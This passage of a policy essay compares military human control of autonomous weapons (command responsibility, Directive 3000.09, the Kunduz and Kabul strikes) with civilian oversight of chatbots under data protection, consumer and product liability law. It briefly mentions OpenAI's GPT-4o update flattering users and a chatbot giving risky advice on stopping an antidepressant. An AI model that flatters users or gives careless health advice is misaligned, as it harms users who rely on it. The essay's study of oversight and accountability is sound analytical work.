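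Nobody has a similar permission to injure chatbot users. A civilian overseer's job is to prevent harm, and no rule allows a provider to injure a certain number of users in exchange for some advantage. A regulator who borrowed the military idea of acceptable collateral harm would introduce a permission that civilian law does not give.

The contrast is weaker for AI systems other than chatbots. A recruiter who confirms a rejection or an official who stops a benefit also authorises harm. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, which tolerates some harm. But a rejected applicant is supposed to be able to contest the decision, which the target of a strike cannot do, and civilian AI products are never intended to injure the public.

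The law on force outside armed conflict is closer to civilian oversight than the laws of war are. Under human rights law, as the ICRC summarises it, police and other security forces may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Proportionality also has a different meaning in this law, because it protects the suspect as well as bystanders. The ICRC therefore expects autonomous weapons aimed at people to be usually unlawful in policing. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the UN draft's general reference to international law because it leaves room for these stricter rules alongside humanitarian law.

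The stricter standard also covers the planning of an operation. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb. The three were unarmed and carried no detonator. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly held this belief, but it found a violation of the right to life, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, made too little allowance for errors in the intelligence, and presented hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties. Similarly, when a clerk approves the recommendation of a system that looks confident, a regulator could examine the people who set up the system and trained the clerk before blaming the clerk.

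### The civilian laws that apply

The AI Act's article on human oversight mostly doesn't apply to general-purpose AI, so a reviewer has to look for a standard in older and broader laws, each of which covers part of what a chatbot does.

**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies whenever a company processes information about identifiable people, and requires that information to be accurate. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. A reviewer can check a statement like this because it is either true or false. Article 22 also limits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa,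 that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the score. It has little bearing on a chatbot that only gives advice.

**Discrimination.** Equality laws in Europe and America forbid employers, and in many cases sellers, landlords and lenders, to treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex or race. They often also cover neutral-looking practices that put one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Since 1978, American agencies have regarded a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.6 and would have to explain it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, although private plaintiffs can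 still bring them. The test compares selection rates between groups, so it can't be applied to one person's conversation with a chatbot.

**Consumer protection.** The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibit companies from misleading their customers. Companies can also be liable for false statements under ordinary negligence law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy, but no such document exists for much of what people ask a general-purpose chatbot.

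A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological injury. But it does not treat information as such as a product. That distinction decided an earlier case against an Austrian newspaper, whose health column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It is hard to predict whether courts will treat a chatbot's bad advice as a product defect or as information, like the newspaper's column. In either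 case, the law takes effect only after the injury.

**Professional licensing.** Doctors, lawyers and therapists need a licence to practise and must meet the standard of a competent member of their profession. Some lawmakers have extended this to AI. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Medical device rules instead depend on the maker's intended purpose for the product, so a company that markets a chatbot for general use mostly stays outside them even if millions of people ask it about their health.

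### Whether to stop a medicine

Imagine a user who writes at midnight that she has taken paroxetine, an antidepressant, for two years, feels well and wants to stop this weekend. Sudden withdrawal can bring dizziness, anxiety and sleep problems, and doctors normally reduce the dose in steps. The chatbot replies that many people stop without serious trouble and wishes her luck. The first statement is true, and the reply could still hurt her. A reviewer who opens the conversation has these laws to work with:

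| Law | What the reviewer could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Whether the company handles her health details lawfully | Whether the advice is sound |
| Discrimination | Whether a protected group gets worse answers | Whether an answer equally poor for everyone is good enough |
| Consumer protection | Whether the company misled her about the chatbot's medical reliability | What the reply should contain if the company promised nothing |
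| Product liability | After an injury, whether the product was as safe as she could expect | How much safety people may expect from a chatbot's advice |
| Licensing and device rules | Whether the company offers the chatbot as a clinician or a medical device | What a general-purpose product may tell a patient |

None of the checks determines whether the reviewer should let the reply stand. Several standards from outside these laws could be used, and they give different results. The reply fails against the manufacturer's leaflet because it omits the warning about sudden withdrawal. A family doctor would want to know the dose, her history and what else she takes before saying anything, a much higher standard that a chatbot could meet only by asking. A cautious company lawyer might want the chatbot to refuse all such questions and refer her to a doctor. That protects the company, but it leaves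 someone who cannot get an appointment for a month to decide alone.

These are disagreements about how much help a machine should give, and better training for reviewers would not resolve them. Two conscientious reviewers could read the same reply and disagree because nobody has told them which standard to apply.

### How firm the military baseline is

The content of humanitarian law is largely settled by comparison. States agree that it applies to autonomous weapons but dispute whether it requires human control at all.

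States set out their positions on human control of weapons at an online meeting of the UN's expert group in May 2025. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) summarises the exchange. It is an unofficial account written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns on the issue. The US delegation objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and that no treaty or customary rule required it. It saw control of a weapon as one of several ways to comply with the law. Britain accepted that humanitarian law contains no separate requirement of control but called control essential for compliance, since people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. Russia said the term had no general relation to international law and was open to different readings. It accepted that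 people can exercise control through limits on targets, time and area, but wanted to leave the methods to each state.

Austria replied that the idea was not far from existing law and cited Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, which covers verifying targets and calling off attacks. The US delegation denied that any rule had developed in that direction.

If control is only a means of complying with the law, a weapon that reliably passed the three tests on its own would weaken the case for involving a person. This objection applies to the British position as well as the American one, although Britain sounds closer to Austria. Governments also disagree about timing. Germany and Australia told the meeting that people will often exercise control before a weapon selects its target. Human Rights Watch answered that someone has to judge proportionality at the time of the attack, because conditions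 change. In the warehouse example, a judgement made at noon would have been out of date by dusk.

The dispute continued after the group adopted its report in September 2026. Türkiye's reading that "control and human judgement" adds nothing to existing law also affected which treaty articles it considered binding. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that paragraphs using the word "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations, and that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also did not accept that all of those paragraphs reflect customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. The United States has not ratified the protocol either, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

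A week later the American delegate praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance", according to the United Nations transcript. This sounds warmer than the 2025 position but is still compatible with treating control as a means. The delegate added that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In November the president of the review conference said the next two years of talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, Yeni Şafak reported.

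The military has an agreed set of tests but no agreement on whether a person must apply them to each attack. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are nearly the reverse, because Article 14 requires human oversight but leaves much of the standard the overseer checks against to other sources. A regulator who copies the military debate about the human role without the tests underlying it copies the more contested part.

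### The freedom to hold fire

Even a machine that passed all three tests might lack a soldier's freedom to hold fire. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do. The two international lawyers still object to them, because the law permits force against lawful targets but never requires it, so a soldier can decline to shoot for any reason. Their best-known example is George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War held his fire at an enemy running along a trench while holding up his trousers, though shooting him would have been legal.

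A weapon that attacks whenever the legal conditions are met would remove this restraint. Force that the law allows in each single case could then be used against every lawful target. They also argue from dignity that people under attack by other people can still hope for a change of heart, however unlikely, while a person facing an autonomous weapon cannot.

Soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to act from anger or revenge. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by resting their case on choice itself, which they value even when it comes from a whim. This is their least convincing step, because if a machine would have killed fewer civilians, it would be difficult to explain to the families of the additional dead that the soldier's whim was worth it. They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, which they think raises the bar for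 using autonomous weapons but does not rule them out. They also concede that engineers might one day program restraint into a weapon, although they see few signs that states plan to.

Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule on human control in humanitarian law. Lawyers could try to derive one from the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that refers to the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. But if general principles can create new duties, others may use military necessity in the same way to justify new harms. Shany and Shereshevsky see a stronger basis in the human right to life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, read that right as including a life with dignity. The committee raised doubts about autonomous weapons without settling the matter, and both scholars would prefer states to write a specific rule.

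The argument covers much less when a person approves a machine's proposal. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that an operator who defers to a decision-support system keeps the formal power to refuse, which is enough for their purpose. They leave open whether such systems are accurate. A year earlier, in *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*, Shany had warned that a person in the loop might be "merely perfunctory" when machines work fast and the organisation wants quick results. He also doubted that the law should go on sorting weapons by their degree of autonomy. The two views are compatible, because a formal power to refuse may matter for dignity and still do nothing to catch errors. The earlier warning is more useful to a civilian regulator, because a job applicant gains little from a recruiter's theoretical power to disagree.

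The point about permission also applies to civilian life. A landlord may be entitled to charge a fee for each late payment but doesn't have to, and the landlord's employee may waive it for a tenant who was in hospital. Software that charges every fee the contract allows would break no law, but it would leave tenants worse off. However, employees tend to be lenient with people they find sympathetic. Orwell spared a man he recognised as a fellow creature, and discrimination law exists partly because people do not extend that recognition evenly. A regulator who wants to keep room for human mercy should therefore ask for records of who receives it.

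### Writing the standard down

A reviewer told to "check that outputs are lawful" would pass the midnight reply about paroxetine. For uses like this one, an oversight duty needs a stated rule that a reviewer can apply. With doctors' help, a regulator might require replies about medicines with known withdrawal effects to warn against stopping suddenly, to name the symptoms that need urgent care, and not to encourage the user to stop without consulting a prescriber. A reviewer could check a reply against that rule in seconds, and a provider could test a model against it before release.

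The norm can be less exact. The proportionality rule sets no numerical limit, but it specifies which harms a commander must count, what to weigh them against and whose knowledge matters. A rule for AI answers to health questions could likewise list the injuries that count, give weight to helping people who cannot reach a doctor, and require that the AI provider be judged on what it knew or should have found out.

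Even this will not settle some questions. There is no agreed amount of time that a lonely adult should spend talking to a chatbot, and a regulator who set one would be deciding how other people live. The regulator could instead require providers to publish their own standards and hold them to those. EU consumer law already does something similar for industry codes of conduct. A company that tells customers it follows a code and then breaks it can be guilty of a misleading practice if the commitment was firm and "capable of being verified". A promise to "care about wellbeing" would not qualify, but a promise to suggest a break after two hours of continuous conversation probably would.

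## Command, discipline and responsibility for harm

A written standard changes conduct only if someone can enforce it. Armed forces do this through the chain of command, in which superiors give orders to their subordinates, receive their reports and answer for their conduct. In civilian AI, contracts connect the companies that build a system with the people who use it, and none of them can give orders to all the others.

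### How an order becomes conduct

Humanitarian law forbids attacks on hospitals. Most soldiers learn this from their superiors, who also write it into the rules of engagement. These rules tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander may forbid all fire within 500 metres of a hospital, even where the law would allow some. Each lower headquarters repeats the limit in its own orders. A soldier commits an offence by disobeying a lawful order and, in most armies, by obeying an obviously criminal one.

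The American directive on autonomous weapons relies on this system. According to *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Orders can also limit a weapon to less than it can technically do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to engage each target.

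Commanders use reports and investigations to find out whether people follow orders. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list and mistook the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. They sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters shortly before firing, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on the list.

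The US military published a redacted report the following April and disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling to removal from command, and nobody faced a court martial. Investigators found breaches of the rules of engagement and of the law of armed conflict, but no war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the penalties inadequate and asked for an independent inquiry.

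The chain of command did not prevent the attack, but afterwards the military could trace everyone involved, obtain their records and punish carelessness that fell short of a crime. The weakness of this process was that the military investigated itself.

### When superiors answer for their subordinates

Command responsibility extends liability from the person who broke a rule to a superior who let it happen. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control, and to make sure their subordinates know the rules. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who knew about it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

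Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, turns such a failure into a crime. To convict a military commander, prosecutors must prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces;
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or were about to;
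- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to refer it for prosecution.

Control depends on what a superior can actually do. In a 1998 case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined control as the "material ability to prevent and punish" offences. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, although the prosecution had no document appointing him. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a well-connected local coordinator, because he had influence but no such power over the guards.

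The conditions for holding a commander responsible can be hard to meet. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed group whose fighters murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court sentenced him to 18 years in 2016, but the appeals judges acquitted him two years later, three to two. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had not properly considered how little a distant commander could do to investigate troops in a foreign country.

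The Rome Statute also covers civilian superiors, such as ministers and company directors, but requires more proof of what they knew. They must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. This difference would matter in a similar rule for AI executives. The testers' doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update might count as information that should have prompted a closer look, but they did not clearly indicate that the model would flatter users. The comparison concerns only how much warning should oblige a superior to act, not how serious the harm was.

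Autonomous weapons fit this law poorly because command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot form a criminal intention. A commander who launches a weapon is still responsible for that decision, and can be directly guilty if the attack was criminal given what the commander knew. The difficult cases involve what happens between the launch and the strike. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts down individual tanks and violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

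*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) sets out the usual conditions for blame: a person must have been free to decide, known enough, been capable of the decision and been able to foresee its consequences. Nobody can meet these conditions while a machine acts faster than people can think. Devitt therefore suggests that commanders decide beforehand, using an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients specify what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would study a system in simulation, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones, and then authorise its future actions on the record.

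This keeps responsibility with an identifiable person, and a company could do much the same before letting an AI agent spend its money. But the medical model is less reassuring here because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders impose them on others. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a document to be of much use. In the swarm example, the document would help only if someone had anticipated scattered tanks.

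An American defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", and never with the software. That leaves open how responsibility is divided between operator and commander. The official also claimed that a human operator had always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, but the directive does not require this.

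### Force outside the state's ranks

A military commander can rely on orders because the state does not allow rival armies. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 by its successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Humanitarian law builds on this in Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, which defines a party's armed forces as units under a command that answers to that party and requires them to have an internal disciplinary system to enforce the law.

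In practice the monopoly is incomplete, because many wars involve armed groups that reject the state's authority. Humanitarian law binds these groups too, and Bemba's prosecution rested on the claim that one of them had a working chain of command. Some groups do have one, with ranks, written codes and courts. Others are loose alliances whose leaders could not stop a massacre if they tried, and leaders who lack control cannot be held liable under command responsibility.

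Contractors are a problem even for states with disciplined armies. In September 2007, guards from the private company Blackwater who were protecting American diplomats killed 17 people in Nisour Square in Baghdad. The guards were outside the military chain of command. American prosecutors took seven years to convict four of them in a civilian court, and President Trump pardoned the four in 2020. The government could end the contract, but it had much less power over what the guards did that day.

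General-purpose AI starts from the opposite position, since no state claims a monopoly on it and hundreds of millions of people use it without asking permission. The US government wants exclusive control only over the AI its own forces use. In June 2026, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that forces depend on. Suppliers are to stay outside the chain of command. But in civilian use, the supplier's ability to switch a system off is one of the few powers that resemble command.

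### A line of contracts

Suppose a company trains a language model and rents out access to it. A small firm builds a tutoring app on the model, and a school buys the app for its pupils. A 14-year-old uses it for homework, then begins talking to it in the evenings about skipping meals.

In EU terms, the first company is the provider of the underlying model, the small firm is the provider of the app, and the school is the app's deployer. The company can change the model for all its customers or cut off the small firm. The small firm can rewrite the app's instructions or close the girl's account. The school can stop using the app or discipline her for what she does in class. Her parents can take away her phone.

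Command responsibility depends on the person with power to stop a wrong also receiving the information about it. Here, different people have the power and the information. The small firm stores the conversations but has never met the girl. Her teachers know her but do not see what she types at night, and the company that trained the model may know neither the girl nor the school. If the small firm had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the company that trained it could not cut off access.

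Contracts fill some of the gap. The small firm has probably accepted the model company's usage policies, and the school has accepted the small firm's terms. If one side breaches a contract, the other is entitled to end it or claim damages. But each contract binds only the parties who signed it, and a company has little commercial reason to search for breaches by customers who pay on time. Losing an account is also a mild penalty when the customer can open one with a competitor within minutes.

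Terms of use can work against the person who was harmed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. In November the company denied causing his death and argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred its use for self-harm. Courts have to decide such claims on their facts. But a company can at least try to use a user's breach of its terms as a defence, whereas when soldiers openly break a rule, their superior faces the question of why he or she did not enforce it.

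### Employers and professions

Employers' powers come closest to a commander's. They can tell staff which AI tools to use and for what, forbid the rest, check compliance within the limits of privacy law, and warn or dismiss people who ignore the rules. The AI Act's requirements for deployers depend on those powers. For example, a bank can tell its loan officers to record a reason each time they accept an AI system's score, and can then identify officers who never record one.

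In most countries employers must also pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had no reason to expect the wrong. This is more useful to an injured person than command responsibility, which depends on what the superior knew. It is also much less severe, because the employer risks money rather than prison.

Professions have their own discipline. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but US federal rules require the lawyer who signs a filing to vouch for it. The judge could easily impose the penalty because the brief was signed and he had authority over the people who signed it.

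An employer has authority over the recruiter who uses a screening tool, but not over members of the public such as the rejected applicant, whose interests can conflict with the employer's. An employer may well discipline staff for working too slowly but never for agreeing with the software too often. Staff can also get round a ban by using a private account on their own phones, much as soldiers can break rules when their officers can't see them.

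### How well the Pentagon enforces its own AI rules

The case for copying command assumes that commands are carried out. American evidence on whether this holds for AI is mixed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible AI policy on 14 October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February. GAO picked ten and surveyed an official involved with each. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

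The projects were assessed against six tenets from a 2021 memo, including oversight, testing, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Most of the ten officials said they had at least begun to follow them. But four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

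Ten projects are too few to describe the department, and the auditors did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, four in ten would be consistent with a true share of about 17% to 69%. The officials were also reporting on their own work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring. The answers are therefore better evidence of how the policy reaches project teams than of how the systems perform.

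Czyz pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction, so people in the department saw them as important but not as rules. As of February 2026, the office meant to help project teams apply them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the office was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

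The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. An older recommendation, to spell out which organisations have which duties in AI collaboration, is also still open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Republican congressman Don Bacon complained at a hearing in 2025 that the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

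A chain of command passes down its leaders' priorities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Project teams that hear this while the office for responsible AI has seven empty posts can infer that speed matters more for their careers. Civilian firms with strong internal hierarchies can have the same problem, so a regulator should not assume that a clear line of authority favours caution.

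### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is under revision. Breaking Defense reported, citing Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, that the original 2012 directive required a review of certain weapons without explaining how to start one. The 2023 version supplied the procedure. So for about a decade, people who wanted to comply with the rule did not necessarily know whom to ask.

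In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the White House defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass towards a lawful objective. The definition omits reporting to superiors and responsibility for subordinates. A separate paragraph keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans, and it does not mention foreign civilians whom a strike might injure.

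The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version, and outsiders cannot tell what will change. The department may have finished a draft and kept it internal. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has long disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

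A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians (Gallego 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes the first fixed revision cycle for the directive but argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security would rather keep the categories and clarify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, since the scattered tanks expose a gap there.

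Congress may take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing weapons review into law and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The military would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and keep a central store of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee assigned performance checks to the Pentagon's independent testing office, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. GAO had warned that staff cuts there would make it hard to oversee testing.

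The department is also building a headquarters for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate its first four-star commander by 7 January 2027 and to have it working by October. A single senior officer would give Congress someone to question. But the command's approved mission concerns speed, scale and cost, and does not include human judgement. If the directive weakens while the command grows, the United States could have a clearer chain of command enforcing a vaguer rule.

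### Who pays the injured

Civilian law does more than humanitarian law for people who have already been hurt. Humanitarian law allows for some civilian deaths in lawful attacks, and it generally gives the survivors no right to compensation. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party that breaks the rules liable to pay "if the case demands", but governments and courts have mostly treated this as an obligation between states. American law also shields the government from claims over combat.

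On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew and analysts had mistaken Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, for an Islamic State bomber. An Air Force review found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. It promised the family a condolence payment, which is voluntary and admits no liability. After the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, where the military did find breaches, families received about $6,000 for each person killed.

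The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing this gap with a form of tort law, which lets the victim of a civil wrong claim money, as after a car accident. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation without anyone having acted with the intention or recklessness that criminal law requires. Because prosecution would then fail, she argued for holding states liable. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all weapons and proposed that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful.

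Paying for lawful harm would give armies a reason to reduce it further than the law requires, and families would not have to prove a crime. But investigators can't easily establish who died in a place that enemy forces hold, and the states that bomb most have the least reason to join such a scheme. Paying for civilian deaths could also make some commanders feel freer to cause them, though that seems unlikely when armies often pay nothing now.

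Contractors are again the exception. In 2024 an American jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis for its part in their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison two decades earlier. The victims could sue CACI because it did not share the government's immunity. The company appealed.

People harmed by civilian AI can hold a company liable without proving that anyone intended the harm. A customer misled by Air Canada's chatbot recovered about C$650 in damages without having to show that anyone at the airline meant to deceive him. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The new EU directive on product liability goes further for injuries, because the claimant does not have to prove fault. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect or its causal role if the technology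 makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

These rights help most when an injury is definite and its cause is visible, and much less when the harm is diffuse. Someone who spent a year confiding in a chatbot and lost touch with friends would struggle to show what the chatbot contributed, and the product rules would not cover loneliness. They don't cover discrimination either. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but abandoned it in 2025. Even so, a claimant with a weak case can put it before a judge, a chance Ahmadi's relatives could not count on.

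### Answerability without a commander

Without a chain of command, no single superior has the information, the power to stop the system and the duty to answer for how they use both. A regulator can't create that role for a product that strangers use at home, but a statute can assign parts of it to people who already have some power over the product.

British banking regulation shows how to hold a named person responsible. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have had written areas of responsibility, and regulators can act against those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many were locked out of their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for his own failure to make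 sure that the supplier was ready, even though the system failure had happened further down a line of contracts.

The same rule would suit the release of a general-purpose model. One executive would sign the decision after receiving the test results and the testers' objections, and a regulator could later ask whether the decision was reasonable on that evidence. The rule would need to protect the executive from scapegoating. If the board can overrule the executive or withhold test results, the penalty falls on someone who lacked the control that the Čelebići judges required.

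Reporting is easier to rebuild, and the AI Act already contains much of it. Deployers of high-risk systems must tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and providers must report them within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The Senate draft for the military also usefully covers near misses, which are more frequent than disasters and teach many of the same lessons. But the threat of punishment can discourage people from reporting them. American aviation therefore generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI regulator could do the same for engineers who report early and reserve its sanctions for firms that conceal incidents.

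For those firms, fines have to be large enough to matter. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a company with €20 billion in sales is €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the nearest civilian equivalent of an order to cease fire. Such an order works on models that a company runs on its own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can stop every copy, even if the Commission orders it, so the last effective decision is whether to release the model.

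## Who does the overseeing: trained operators and the public

Armed forces also choose the people who operate a weapon, train them for months and can remove them from the crew. Nobody chooses who uses a chatbot, and few users have read its instructions. Armed forces trust human oversight largely because they believe training makes people good at it, but some of the best-documented failures involve trained crews.

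### From recruit to certified operator

The US Army tests the aptitude of recruits who will operate Patriot, its ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and checks their backgrounds before giving them access to secret equipment. After basic training, they spend several months learning the radar, consoles and procedures. In their unit, they train as part of a crew, which must pass graded exercises before going on duty and repeat them at intervals.

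Even a certified crew's authority to fire depends on the current weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may engage anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to what they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" to self-defence or a direct order. A commander can change the status, and with it the operator's authority to fire, at any time. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that even the American definition of an autonomous weapon assumes an operator who activates it.

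Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, such people should understand what the weapon can and cannot do and its likely effects in different circumstances. States should help them understand this through training, instructions, realistic simulations and interfaces that people can follow, and should take steps against automation bias. The draft extends the training to the chain of command, which makes sense because a commander who misunderstands a weapon can order a competent operator to use it in the wrong place.

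Two researchers at the British defence ministry's science laboratory break control down further. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, use six dimensions developed by a NATO research team:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- a means of changing what the system does, in real time or by setting limits beforehand;
- time to take in information and decide;
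- an accurate enough picture of the situation;
- an understanding of the system and where its information comes from;
- the ability to predict how it will behave.

A person who is badly short of these has only "nominal" control, and is there to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame. Training mostly improves the last two and helps with the fourth. The others depend on designers and superiors, so training cannot give an operator more time or a working stop button.

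Understanding an AI system includes knowing that it errs differently from a person. A machine-learning model returns the answer that its training data make most likely, and a wrong answer can look just as confident as a right one. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of an inspection model that classifies 95% of images correctly. If inspecting one item takes 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An operator told only that the model is 95% accurate would expect most inspections to be error-free. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr want everyone involved to understand this, including people with no technical role.

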